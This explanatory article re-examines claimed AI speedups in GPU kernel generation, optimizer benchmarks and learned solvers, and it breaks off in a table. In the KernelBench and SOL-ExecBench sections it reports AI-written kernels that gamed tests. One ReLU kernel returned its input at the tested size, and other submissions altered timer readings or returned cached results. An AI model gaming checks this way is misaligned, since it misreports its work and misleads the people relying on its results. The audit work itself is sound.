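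The first of the two main changes to the test was to switch on TF32 in the PyTorch baseline. Recent Nvidia GPUs have circuits called Tensor Cores that multiply matrices very quickly. TF32 lets these circuits process ordinary 32-bit numbers by rounding them to fewer digits, which can make large multiplications up to eight times faster. PyTorch users can turn it on with one line of code, and the loss of accuracy rarely matters for neural networks. TF32 was off in the original KernelBench baseline, so a generated kernel could get a large speedup just by using it.

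The second change was a set of hidden tests. The original inputs for many tasks are random numbers between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues tested each kernel on these inputs and on versions multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1, and marked it wrong if it failed on any of them. They kept the original input sizes, because programmers legitimately write kernels for one size. They timed the kernels only on the original inputs.

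| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks faster than PyTorch | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 53.0% | 0.88x |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.7% | 51.4% | 0.80x |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.9% | 39.7% | 0.61x |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 42.1% | 0.60x |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.3% | 40.5% | 0.57x |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 42.9% | 0.48x |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.5% | 40.9% | 0.47x |

No model averaged more than 1x at any of the three levels. Under the original rules, GPT-5.5 had scored 1.43x.

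### How much came from each correction

The next table shows how much of GPT-5.5's fall came from each of the two changes. The Level 3 starting figure is an approximation calculated here from the overall averages.

| Level | Original rules | Loss from the TF32 baseline | Loss from the hidden tests | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, single operations | 1.37x | 23% | 15% | 0.90x |
| 2, chains of operations | 1.67x | 47% | 3% | 0.85x |
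| 3, whole networks | about 1.15x | most of the fall | a small part | 0.92x |

The baseline matters most at Level 2, where it accounts for nearly all of the fall. Most Level 2 tasks contain a large matrix multiplication or a convolution, a similar operation common in image models, and TF32 speeds up both. It doesn't speed up simple operations like ReLU, which make up much of Level 1. Hidden tests matter more at Level 1 than at Level 2, but the baseline still reduced the average speedup more than the hidden tests did.

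Counting affected tasks gives a different result from averaging speedups, because a hidden-test failure removes a kernel completely, while TF32 changes the ratios of many kernels that remain in the average. At Level 1, at least one of the seven models had a kernel that passed the original check and failed the hidden tests on 26 of the 100 tasks. On 16 others, the new baseline at least halved some model's speedup. At Level 2, the hidden tests alone affected 2 tasks, the baseline alone affected 32, and both affected 5. In all, 162 of the 250 tasks showed neither effect, so most of the original benchmark was sound. But anyone using the average speedup to track AI progress would have credited the models with the effect of a PyTorch setting.

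### A 374x speedup from doing nothing

The largest single speedup in the study was GPT-5.5's 374x for ReLU. Every test input was positive, and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the correct output was identical to the input. GPT-5.5's program returned the input when it was the size used in the test, and ran a proper ReLU kernel for any other size. The timing was accurate, but the program did almost no work during the timed run. The hidden test with negative numbers revealed that the program had skipped the ReLU computation.

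Simple arithmetic would also have shown that the 374x speedup was not genuine. The input has 4,096 × 393,216 entries of 4 bytes each, or 6.4 gigabytes. A real ReLU kernel has to read all of it and write the same amount back, which is 12.9 gigabytes. The H200 can move 4.8 terabytes per second, so the job takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. For a 374x speedup, PyTorch would have to take at least a second, but Stanford's lab timed its ReLU task at about 7 milliseconds on an H100, which has slower memory.

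This kernel alone raised the geometric mean of the 100 Level 1 tasks by about 6%, because the hundredth root of 374 is about 1.06.

KernelBench's instructions to the model include the code that generates the test inputs, so GPT-5.5 could see that the inputs would all be positive. Another GPT-5.5 kernel failed the hidden tests for a different reason. It calculated a variance (a measure of spread) with a shortcut formula that subtracts two nearly equal numbers, which magnifies rounding errors. The kernel was accurate on inputs between 0 and 1 but wrong by up to 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large. This is an ordinary programming mistake that a user could easily run into.

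The hidden tests also miss some errors. In one task, which required an average over about a billion entries, Kimi K2.6's kernel matched predictions with the wrong targets. Because the predictions and targets were both random, the average came out almost the same, and the kernel scored 8.3x. To find more cases, Zhang and colleagues had two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, and the researchers judged that four of these gamed the test. When the researchers removed the test inputs from the instructions for those four tasks, the models wrote correct kernels.

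The four cases are 0.9% of the surviving fast kernels, but that is a low estimate. One judge alone flagged another 42. Zhang and colleagues consider most of these arguable differences in rare cases, such as the handling of invalid numbers, but they accept that eight contain incorrect algebra whose errors were too small for the test to detect. If all the flags were justified except the two that the researchers cleared, the share would be about 10%. The judges were also two of the seven models tested, though each judged all the kernels, not just its own.

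### Is 0.88x too harsh?

The 0.88x average includes every slow kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote, but a programmer would not have to use those. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks, and a programmer who used only the faster kernels and kept PyTorch's code for the other tasks would save time overall. The average is a fair measure of how well the model writes kernels in general, but it understates how useful the kernels are to anyone who tests them first.

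The TF32 correction may also have created a smaller unfairness in the other direction. In one Level 2 task, a matrix multiplication precedes four simple steps. GPT-5.5 left the multiplication to Nvidia's standard library and fused the other steps, and the result ran at 0.21x PyTorch's speed. Zhang and colleagues explain that the multiplication takes most of the time, so fusion can save little. But they estimate that PyTorch needs about 0.8 milliseconds for the multiplication and 0.15 for everything else, which means GPT-5.5's program took about 4.5 milliseconds. The small savings from fusion can't explain a slowdown that large.

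A more likely cause is that the multiplication in GPT-5.5's program ran without TF32 while the baseline's ran with it. If so, part of the fall to 0.88x reflects a setting that the models left off rather than the quality of their code. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their correction penalizes models for handing work to the library.

The score also depends on how much rounding error the test allows. Zhang and colleagues accepted differences of up to 0.001. With a limit of 0.0001, which they describe as KernelBench's default, GPT-5.5's Level 1 speedup rises from 0.90x to 1.25x, but only because fewer kernels pass (83% instead of 99%) and those that fail tend to be slow. The failing kernels compute long sums, where adding the numbers in a different order slightly changes the result even when the kernel is correct. The looser limit is therefore the better choice, but the claim that no model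 beats PyTorch at any level depends on it.

The baseline also favors the AI models because it omits torch.compile, PyTorch's compiler, which fuses operations automatically. Zhang and colleagues left it out because it fails on some programs, and they expect that including it would widen the gap at Levels 2 and 3.

The largest limitation is that the models wrote each kernel in a single turn, whereas human programmers and AI agents compile their code, time it and revise it. The study also used models available in May 2026. Its results therefore don't show what agents or later models can do.

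### Gains that survived the checks

Zhang and colleagues repeated their test in BF16, a 16-bit number format that uses Tensor Cores by default, so neither side could gain from a forgotten setting. GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.63x PyTorch's speed at Level 2 and 1.12x at Level 3, but still only 0.90x at Level 1. Five of the seven models beat PyTorch at Level 2. All these kernels had to pass the hidden tests.

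They explain that Tensor Cores process BF16 numbers twice as fast as TF32, while memory speed stays the same. Multiplication therefore takes up less of the total time, and the memory traffic that fusion saves accounts for a larger share. In the task where GPT-5.5 had scored 0.21x, the same approach gave 1.70x in BF16. The BF16 averages cover fewer kernels, because GPT-5.5 solved 84.5% of the Level 2 tasks in BF16, compared with 99% in the 32-bit test.

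The BF16 result is probably the better guide to current practice. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) collects 235 kernel tasks from 124 recent AI models. BF16 was the main format in 107 of the tasks, and 32-bit numbers were the main format in 79.

Some individual gains were much larger. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, that ran 8.5 times as fast as the reference and used about half the memory. The reference program calculates GELU in seven steps, each of which reads from and writes to main memory. The new kernel reads each number once, does all seven steps and writes the answer, which cuts memory traffic to about a seventh. The kernel passed every hidden test with negligible error. The gain is real for anyone running the seven-step version, but torch.compile combines steps like these automatically and would probably remove much of the advantage.

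Results for memory use were also mixed. GPT-5.5's kernels used less memory than PyTorch on 82% of Level 1 tasks, often without being faster, but on only 36% of Level 3 tasks. Across all levels, 28% of its correct kernels increased peak memory, which can make even a faster kernel useless if it no longer fits on the GPU. The original KernelBench did not measure peak memory.

### Measuring the distance from the hardware's limit

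A speedup always depends on the baseline, so some researchers compare kernels with the fastest time that the hardware allows. They call this the speed-of-light limit. A kernel has to do a certain amount of arithmetic and move a certain amount of data, and the GPU has a maximum rate for each. The slower of the two sets the limit:

T_limit = max(operations ÷ peak operations per second, bytes ÷ peak bytes per second)

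Stanford's lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in BF16 on an H100. The arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds and the data transfer at least 0.03, so a kernel that appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds must have skipped something.

In SOL-ExecBench, Lin and colleagues at Nvidia turn this limit into a score between 0 and 1:

S = 1 ÷ (1 + (T_kernel − T_limit) ÷ (T_baseline − T_limit))

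A kernel scores 1 if it reaches the limit, 0.5 if it only matches the baseline, and 0 if it is incorrect. For example, if the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67 and one that takes 200 scores 0.25.

Lin and colleagues tested an AI agent system on their 235 tasks, using Nvidia's B200 GPU. The agents could submit code, see its timing and improve it over several rounds. Their median score was 0.732, with the PyTorch reference program as the baseline. Under the scoring formula, that means closing about 63% of the gap between the reference and the hardware limit. The median speedup ranged from 2.0x for single operations to 3.4x for a group of tasks taken from working language-model systems.

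The submissions behind these gains had to pass stricter checks than KernelBench's. Lin and colleagues rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common fault, found in 259 of them, was using lower numerical precision than the task required. Others changed the timer's readings, did work that the timer didn't measure, or returned an answer saved from an earlier run. The speedups still call for some caution, because Lin and colleagues wrote the reference programs to be clear and portable, not fast.

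The case for the new score is partly weaker than the paper suggests. A kernel's speedup had almost no correlation (0.10) with how far it remained from the hardware limit, so a kernel could be ten times faster than PyTorch and still take ten times as long as necessary. This is good evidence that speedup alone is a poor measure of the room left for improvement. But the paper also validates the score by its 0.98 correlation with the share of the gap to the hardware limit that a kernel closes. If that share is *h*, the formula reduces to S = 1 ÷ (2 − *h*), so the close match follows from algebra and would appear with any data. The paper also describes 3x speedups that closed less than a fifth of the gap. No single measurement can show this under the paper's own definition, because cutting the time to a third closes at least two-thirds of the gap.

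The score still depends on a baseline. Nvidia plans to replace the PyTorch reference with the agents' best programs, keep these private for now, and update them as better ones appear. A kernel's score could then fall without any change in its speed. The hardware limit is an estimate based only on the size of the data, so it doesn't account for legitimate shortcuts for data with a special structure. A GPU that slows down to save power may also never reach it. The limit is therefore most reliable for flagging impossible results. *CANN Bench* (2026) combines hardware limits with hidden test cases for NPUs, another type of AI chip, and gives credit for speed only if it detects the submitted kernel running on the chip.

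### Kernels inside working software

A faster kernel may make little difference to the program that uses it. If a kernel takes 10% of a program's running time, doubling the kernel's speed cuts the total time by 5%, a 1.05x speedup. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts AI-written kernels into complete AI software and measures the effect on the whole system.

The 31 tasks came from changes that developers had already accepted into PyTorch and two systems for running language models, vLLM and SGLang. The kernels were written in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU code. Five model setups, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ran as agents that could explore the existing code. A kernel counted as a success if it passed the same unit tests as the developers' version, did not reduce the language model's accuracy, and was no more than 2% slower in the complete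 system.

Of the 155 attempts, 67 passed all the unit tests, but only 29 (18.7%) succeeded overall. Fewer than half of the kernels that passed all the unit tests preserved the model's accuracy, so small numerical errors that pass a unit test can still damage a model's answers. The kernels that passed had little effect on speed. On average, the first token arrived 1.06 times as fast as with the developers' code, and later tokens arrived 0.96 times as fast.

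This average of about 1x is better than the same result would be on KernelBench, because the baseline is code that specialists had optimized and reviewed. An AI model matched that code in 29 attempts. The models did better at improving an existing kernel (15 successes in 65 attempts) than at writing a new one (3 in 55). The sample is small, and the tests ran on RTX 3090s, which are older consumer graphics cards, so the speeds may differ on the data-center GPUs that usually run this software.

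## Controlled re-runs of faster training methods

A better optimizer should reduce the number of training steps, whereas a faster kernel shortens each step. Papers on new optimizers have claimed that they train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual baseline. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) tuned AdamW as thoroughly as its rivals and found speedups of at most 1.4x, falling to about 1.1x on the largest models they trained. Other experiments suggest that one rival, Muon, keeps more of its advantage than that, but they don't support a 2x speedup.

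### What an optimizer does

At each training step, the program feeds the model a batch of text and computes the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted each next token. It also computes the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. The optimizer then uses the gradient to update the weights. The simplest optimizer multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights.

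AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight: *m*, of the gradient, and *v*, of the squared gradient. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, it changes each weight *w* as follows:

new *w* = *w* − η × *m* ÷ √*v* − η × λ × *w*

Averaging smooths out the noise between batches. Dividing by √*v* makes the steps about the same size for weights with small and large gradients. The last term pulls every weight slightly towards zero.

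AdamW updates each weight separately, although most of a model's weights belong to matrices. Muon, introduced in 2024, works on a whole matrix at once. A gradient matrix usually has a few strong directions and many weak ones, so an ordinary gradient step changes the model mostly along the strong ones. Muon averages recent gradients and then replaces the average with approximately the nearest orthogonal matrix, which is equally strong in every direction. Shampoo and SOAP achieve a similar balance by keeping statistics on each matrix's rows and columns, which takes more memory. Wen and colleagues call Muon, Shampoo and SOAP "matrix-based optimizers".

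Whoever trains the model has to choose η, λ, the length of the running averages and the batch size. The learning rate also needs a schedule, which usually rises during a short warm-up and falls close to zero by the end of training.

### Why one optimizer's settings don't suit another

The optimizer Lion uses only the sign of its averaged gradient, so apart from weight decay it moves every weight by the learning rate, η. AdamW moves a weight by η × *m* ÷ √*v*, where *m* is the averaged gradient and *v* is the averaged squared gradient. This step is smaller when successive gradients disagree. If the gradients are pure noise and each new one counts for a tenth of the average *m*, then *m* ÷ √*v* has a typical size of √(0.1 ÷ 1.9), or about 0.23. In that case, a tester who gives both optimizers the same learning rate makes Lion's steps more than four times as large as AdamW's.

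The weight decay must also change, because the pull of the weights towards zero is proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay (η × λ). If Lion needs a quarter of AdamW's learning rate, it needs four times the weight decay for an equal pull. Wen and colleagues found a difference of this kind, with the best weight decay about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

The result of an optimizer comparison can depend on whether settings were copied or retuned. Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*, examined LARS and LAMB, two optimizers that had become popular for training with very large batches. LAMB's creators had claimed that Adam couldn't match it beyond 16,384 examples per batch. Once retuned, Adam beat LAMB at the largest batch sizes, up to 65,536. On an image recognition task, LARS and an older method, Nesterov momentum, both reached a median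 accuracy of 75.97% over 50 runs.

In the same study, changing only the shape of the warm-up for both methods reversed their order on that task. When the learning rate rose in a straight line, LARS scored 75.97% and Nesterov momentum 75.79%. When it rose along a curve, LARS scored 75.69% and Nesterov momentum 75.92%.

### Tuning everything, including the baseline

Many papers on new optimizers took their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe, a 100-million-parameter model trained up to twice as fast. Tuning the AdamW baseline can therefore produce the entire 2x speedup that most of these papers claimed for their new optimizers.

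They then compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. The amount of training text ranged from 1 to 8 times the Chinchilla amount, which is about 20 tokens per parameter and takes its name from a 2022 study of how to divide a training budget between model size and data. They tuned the optimizers in three phases:

1. For six combinations of model size and data, they changed one setting at a time, tried every value on a list, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They went through the settings repeatedly until nothing helped.
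2. For six more combinations, they retuned only the settings whose best value had shifted with model size or data. AdamW had four of these (learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size), while Muon had only the learning rate.
3. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, where full tuning costs too much, they fitted a formula to the twelve earlier results and used it to predict the best settings. To check it, they tuned AdamW fully at that size, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

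The speedup is the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss divided by the number the other optimizer needs. If Muon reaches some loss after 10 billion tokens, and AdamW would need 13 billion according to the curve fitted to its results, Muon's speedup is 1.3x.

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup over AdamW | Speedup measured by Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2x | about 1.3x on small models, 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters |
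| SOAP | 1.4x | about 1.3x on small models, 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters |
| MARS | 2x | under 1.2x on average |
| Cautious AdamW | 2x | under 1.2x on average |
| Sophia | 2x | no significant gain below 0.5 billion parameters |

SOAP's claim held up best, and the SOAP paper was among the few that tuned the AdamW baseline separately. The Sophia paper also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but its software didn't fully shuffle the training text. According to Wen and colleagues, this made AdamW work best at a much lower learning rate than it does on shuffled text. A carefully tuned baseline can therefore still be weak because of a fault elsewhere in the code.

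The gains of the matrix-based optimizers grew with the amount of data but shrank with model size, falling to 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues measure these gains in tokens rather than time. They note that good software can keep the extra time per step below 10%, but a delay close to that would cancel most of a 1.1x gain. After training on 193 billion tokens, the 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with Muon also did no better on ten benchmarks than the one trained with AdamW, averaging 66.98% compared with 67.15%.

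Wen and colleagues also fitted curves to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would perform slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the Chinchilla amount of data. I would not put much weight on this prediction, because it extrapolates to almost six times the size of the largest model they trained and depends on small differences in loss.

### How an unfinished run can mislead

Some papers compare loss curves partway through training, when the learning rate is still high. A high learning rate makes the weights jump around the values they are approaching, which adds loss that disappears as the learning rate falls. In the invented example below, A is the baseline and B is a new optimizer with a lower learning rate. Each loss is the sum of a lasting part and the temporary part caused by the jumping.

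| Step | Learning rate, as a share of its peak | Loss with A | Loss with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 3.00 + 0.20 = 3.20 | 3.06 + 0.04 = 3.10 |
| 9,000 | 50% | 2.99 + 0.10 = 3.09 | 3.05 + 0.02 = 3.07 |
| 10,000 | 0% | 2.98 + 0 = 2.98 | 3.04 + 0 = 3.04 |

At step 8,000, B appears to be well ahead, and A needs almost 1,000 more steps to reach the same loss. But A ends with the better model, because it had been making more lasting progress all along, though the jumping hid it.

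Wen and colleagues saw the curves of real optimizers cross in this way, sometimes more than once, and recommend comparing only finished runs. They report that Kaddour and colleagues had observed the same reversals in *No Train No Gain* (2023), which tested Sophia and other supposedly faster training methods on older kinds of language model. Properly tuned AdamW remained competitive in those tests too.

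### A second benchmark with different winners

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) did a similar study at about the same time, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained 2,900 models, with up to 720 million parameters, and used about 30,000 GPU hours. They agree with Wen and colleagues that weight decay matters and that the learning rate should fall almost to zero. But at 720 million parameters, their best optimizers were AdEMAMix and MARS, ahead of Muon. AdEMAMix and MARS both modify how AdamW averages its gradients.

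Wen and colleagues didn't test AdEMAMix, so the low upper limit they found for speedups doesn't apply to it. Xu reports that in the largest comparison by AdEMAMix's creators, a model trained with it on 101 billion tokens matched one trained with AdamW on 197 billion, but Xu doesn't think others can count on this gain. The actual conflict is over MARS, which both teams tested against Muon with opposite results.

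Wen and colleagues attribute most of the conflict to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of roughly 20,000 and 130,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches produce noisy gradients, which should favor methods that average out noise.

This explanation fits MARS poorly. In tests by Semenov and colleagues, MARS did badly with the smallest batches, improved as the batches grew, and was near the top at 720 million parameters with batches of 1 million tokens. Wen and colleagues offer a second explanation for those larger runs, which seems more likely. Semenov and colleagues used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, partly carried over from smaller models, whereas Wen and colleagues found that 0.004 to 0.008 worked best on models of 520 million parameters. Wen and colleagues also tuned Muon's learning rate for matrices separately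 from its learning rate for word embeddings.

Batch size can change the ranking of other optimizers. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) retuned five optimizers at each of four batch sizes and trained every model on about 1.7 billion tokens. SOAP had the lowest loss from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch, but at 2 million it ranked third, with a loss 0.021 higher than Shampoo's. Muon's loss was 0.0035 lower than Shampoo's at 512,000 tokens and 0.0037 higher at 2 million. The test didn't include MARS or AdEMAMix, so it doesn't settle the dispute with Semenov and colleagues. Kaiyue Wen is also an author of both papers that cite batch size as the cause.

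Dang and colleagues also proved that such a reversal can happen even with perfect tuning. They compared plain gradient descent with Newton's method, which divides each step by the curvature of the loss in that direction. Dividing by the small curvature of a flat direction makes the steps larger and amplifies any noise. With one example per batch, this noise can make Newton's method worse than gradient descent. If all the data go into a single batch, there is little noise and only one step to take. Newton's method can then land close to the minimum in every direction, while gradient descent has to use the same learning rate for flat and steep directions.

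Semenov and colleagues also showed that SOAP's reported advantage over AdamW depended on the baseline's settings. They first trained models of 583 million parameters with settings like those in SOAP's original paper. They then raised the weight decay to 0.1, let the learning rate fall further and removed an extra term from the loss. With these better settings, AdamW overtook SOAP. SOAP was also the only optimizer with noticeably slower steps, and the slowdown grew with model size.

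The original version of Muon applied no weight decay to the matrices and did poorly in the tests. Moonshot AI's corrected version did well at every size. A benchmark of Muon can give good or bad results depending on which version the testers use.

### Muon on larger models

Moonshot's researchers reported that Muon was consistently about twice as fast as AdamW on models of 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues object that Moonshot used the same learning rate and weight decay for both optimizers, judged some runs before they had finished, and tested only the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. Essential AI's *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) favors Muon as a replacement for AdamW but found that it saved only 10% to 15% of the tokens, a speedup of 1.11x to 1.18x.

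Companies have nevertheless trusted Muon with very expensive runs. Moonshot used it to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens, according to *MuonAll* (2025). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the company's later Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in loss, and that the developers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 also chose Muon. These runs are good evidence that Muon is stable at large scale, but measuring how much faster it is than AdamW would require training the same model again with AdamW.

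*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison, made at Nvidia. The researchers trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens and one with 72 billion on 1 trillion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The table gives some of the models' benchmark scores, in percent.

| Model | Optimizer | Tokens per batch | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | Coding | Math | Common sense |
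|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | AdamW | 25 million | 54.5 | 62.2 | 79.7 | 81.9 |
| 30 billion | Muon | 25 million | 58.2 | 62.2 | 82.5 | 82.4 |
| 30 billion | Muon | 50 million | 56.8 | 63.7 | 81.6 | 82.3 |
| 30 billion | Muon | 75 million | 55.6 | 61.9 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| 72 billion | AdamW | 25 million | 57.5 | 59.0 | 84.0 | 82.7 |
| 72 billion | Muon | 50 million | 59.6 | 63.5 | 80.8 | 83.3 |

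The first two rows are the fairest comparison, since only the optimizer differs. Muon is ahead on knowledge and math, level on coding and slightly ahead on common sense. When the batch tripled, Muon's knowledge score fell from 58.2 to 55.6, which fits a small loss better than the continued improvement that Khona and colleagues report. In the 72-billion-parameter comparison, both the optimizer and the batch size differ. The Muon run also started with small batches and enlarged them in stages, which Khona and colleagues did only in their large-batch runs. AdamW was still 3 points better at math.

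They also didn't tune each optimizer separately. They scaled Muon's updates to the same average size as AdamW's and used the same learning rate for both. Since their main AdamW baseline came from an existing Nvidia model, any poorly matched settings probably hurt Muon more than AdamW. The results therefore count against the prediction that Muon falls behind at 7 billion parameters, but they don't give a reliable speedup ratio.

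### Could both results be right?

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) present the most direct challenge to the finding that the gain shrinks. They copied Wen and colleagues' model shapes, from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and found a steady speedup of about 1.4x for Muon, SOAP and Shampoo. They tuned each optimizer thoroughly on the smallest model only. For larger models, they changed the learning rate by a formula derived for each optimizer and reduced the weight decay in proportion to the model's width (the size of its internal vectors).

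When Qiu and colleagues left the settings unchanged as the models grew, the speedup quickly vanished. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, the speedup fell below 1.1x at 1.4 billion parameters, similar to Wen and colleagues' result. Small errors in the settings matter because loss falls very slowly as computing power grows. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in the computation needed to reach it.

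Wen and colleagues did retune the learning rate at every size up to 520 million parameters. They kept Muon's weight decay fixed because one value had stayed within 0.0064 of the best loss in all six combinations of their first phase. Under Qiu and colleagues' rule, a difference of 0.0064 on a loss of about 3 corresponds to roughly 4% of the computation, which is too little to reduce the speedup from 1.4x to 1.1x. The settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models are more doubtful, because they came from the fitted formula and the full check that Wen and colleagues describe was for AdamW. If the formula worked less well for Muon, that alone would have shrunk the speedup.

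Batch size may explain another part of the difference. Essential AI's researchers found that Muon's saving in tokens stays constant or grows as batches get larger. Khona and colleagues used batches of at least 25 million tokens, far larger than those in the smaller studies. Developers of large models want large batches because they let more GPUs work at once. If Muon lets a company double the batch size without harming training, the company can use twice as many GPUs and finish in about half the time. The number of training tokens stays the same, so a speedup measured in tokens doesn't include this benefit.

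A convincing test would train models of around 7 billion parameters with both optimizers, tune the learning rate, weight decay and batch size separately for each, and report tokens and elapsed time for finished runs. Until someone does this, a reasonable range for Muon's gain in tokens is 1.1x to 1.4x. That range is wide enough to matter to forecasters who multiply several such gains together.

### AlgoPerf: a fixed budget for tuning

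Even researchers who tune carefully can spend more effort on one optimizer than on another. AlgoPerf, a public benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, has rules that limit tuning effort. Entrants can change the training algorithm but not the model or the hardware, and the score depends on how quickly each model reaches a set level of quality. The tasks include recognizing images and speech, translating text and predicting molecular properties.

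In one division, entrants submit a single range of settings for all tasks. The organizers draw five combinations from it, run them all and keep the fastest. They repeat this five times and take the median, so that one lucky run can't decide the result. In the self-tuning division, an entry gets a single attempt, and any time it spends adjusting its own settings counts towards the result.

The final score rewards reliability as well as speed. For each entry, the organizers calculate the share of tasks it completed within a given multiple of the fastest entry's time, such as 1.5 times. They then average this share over all multiples up to a limit. An entry gets no credit for a task if it misses the target.

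*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first competition, which had 18 entries. A version of Shampoo won the division with five attempts. It trained models about 28% faster on average than the baseline, a well-tuned relative of AdamW, even counting the extra time its steps take. Schedule-Free AdamW, which needs no learning-rate schedule, won the self-tuning division and was about 8% faster than the baseline there. These averages treat a failed run as if it had reached the target just as time ran out, so they overstate the speed of entries that failed. No entry reached the target on all eight tasks.

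*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the benchmark's self-tuning division, with a language-modeling task added. Of the 13 entries, Schedule-Free AdamW again came first. An entry labeled AdEMAMix came second, but its settings delayed the method's distinctive feature for so long that it was in effect a very well-tuned AdamW. An entry that used AdEMAMix as its creators intended finished lower.

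Muon came sixth. This is compatible with its gains in language modeling, because the rules required one group of settings to work on nine very different tasks, with only the batch size free to vary. Muon often came close to the target without reaching it, and when Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 12% easier, it rose to first place. But easing targets by the same percentage shortens training far more on some tasks than on others. With targets 10% easier, the baseline needed about 75% of its original time on the language task and only about 5% on an ad-click prediction task.

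## Re-runs of learned solvers and chip designers against classical software

Researchers have trained neural networks to do jobs usually done by classical software, such as designing a bracket, simulating a fluid or arranging the parts of a chip. A classical program computes each answer from scratch, while a network trained on many worked examples can often answer in under a second, so papers report speedups in the hundreds or thousands. Some of that advantage is real, because the network does a small, fixed amount of work per answer. But its answers are usually less accurate, the classical program it is compared with may be slow for its kind, and the reported time normally excludes training. When auditors matched the accuracy and used faster classical code, many of the largest speedups shrank to single digits or became slowdowns, though a few remained large.

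### From 134x to 3.47x

In October 2026, Yang and Wang examined one such speedup in topology optimization, which decides where to put a limited amount of material so that a structure is as stiff as possible. The classical program divides the available space into a grid of small squares. In each round, it solves a large system of equations to find how the current layout bends under its load, then moves material to where it adds the most stiffness. OAT (Optimize Any Topology), a diffusion model like those that generate images, produces a finished layout directly.

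| Comparison on a 256 × 256 grid | OAT's speedup |
|---|---|
| Times published by OAT's creators | 134x |
| The same two programs on one workstation | 78.6x |
| Efficient classical code, same algorithm and number of rounds | 18.6x |
| Efficient classical code, stopped when its design matches OAT's | 3.47x |

Moving both programs to one workstation cut the speedup by a factor of 1.7. That factor reflects all the differences between the two setups, including hardware and software versions. The change is small enough to suggest the published timings were sound.

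Switching to a faster equation solver cut the speedup by another factor of 4.2. The classical program still ran 150 rounds of the same algorithm, so this step measures only the effect of better-written code. Other researchers had published every component of the faster version before OAT appeared, so OAT's creators could have used them.

The last step, a factor of 5.4, accounts for design quality. OAT needs 0.47 seconds per layout, and the efficient classical program needs 8.76 seconds for 150 rounds. But on one test problem, the classical design was already as good as OAT's after 15 rounds, so the other 135 shouldn't count in a speed comparison.

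This last figure favors the classical program because Yang and Wang chose the stopping point afterwards. They ran the program separately with budgets from 5 to 150 rounds, scored all the designs, and took the time of the shortest run that matched OAT. A user would have to check the design along the way to know when to stop, and the timing leaves out those checks. They also ran OAT on one design at a time, without the batching in its own script, so OAT may do better when someone needs many designs at once.

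Some of their other choices favor OAT. Their original rule, fixed before the runs, compared only stiffness and gave OAT a speedup of 1.72x. They later added a limit on material, because the scoring program rounds half-filled squares to solid or empty, which can add material and so make a design stiffer. Under the stricter rule, the speedup rose to 3.47x, and the classical program matched OAT on only three of the five test problems. With 25 problems, the two rules gave 1.47x and 1.59x. A range of 1.5x to 3.5x is a better summary than any single figure. On a smaller 64 × 64 grid, where the published times imply an 18x speedup, OAT ran at 0.62x the speed of the classical program on a GPU and 1.91x the speed of a CPU version.

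### Methods that lost their advantage, and two that kept it

Yang and Wang tested released code for seven other methods. They could compare five of them with classical software at a stated quality or at convergence.

| Method | Published speedup | Speedup in the re-run |
|---|---|---|
| HGTO, which represents the design as a neural network | 4.2x and 9.6x | 0.15x to 0.5x |
| Network that estimates heat conductivity | 2,280x to 24,747x | 3.6x |
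| VoroTO, which designs fine cellular structures | 20,775x | 0.2x |
| One-shot design generator | about 10,000x | 16,000x to 17,000x |
| Network inside a phase-field optimizer | 1.16x | 1.145x |

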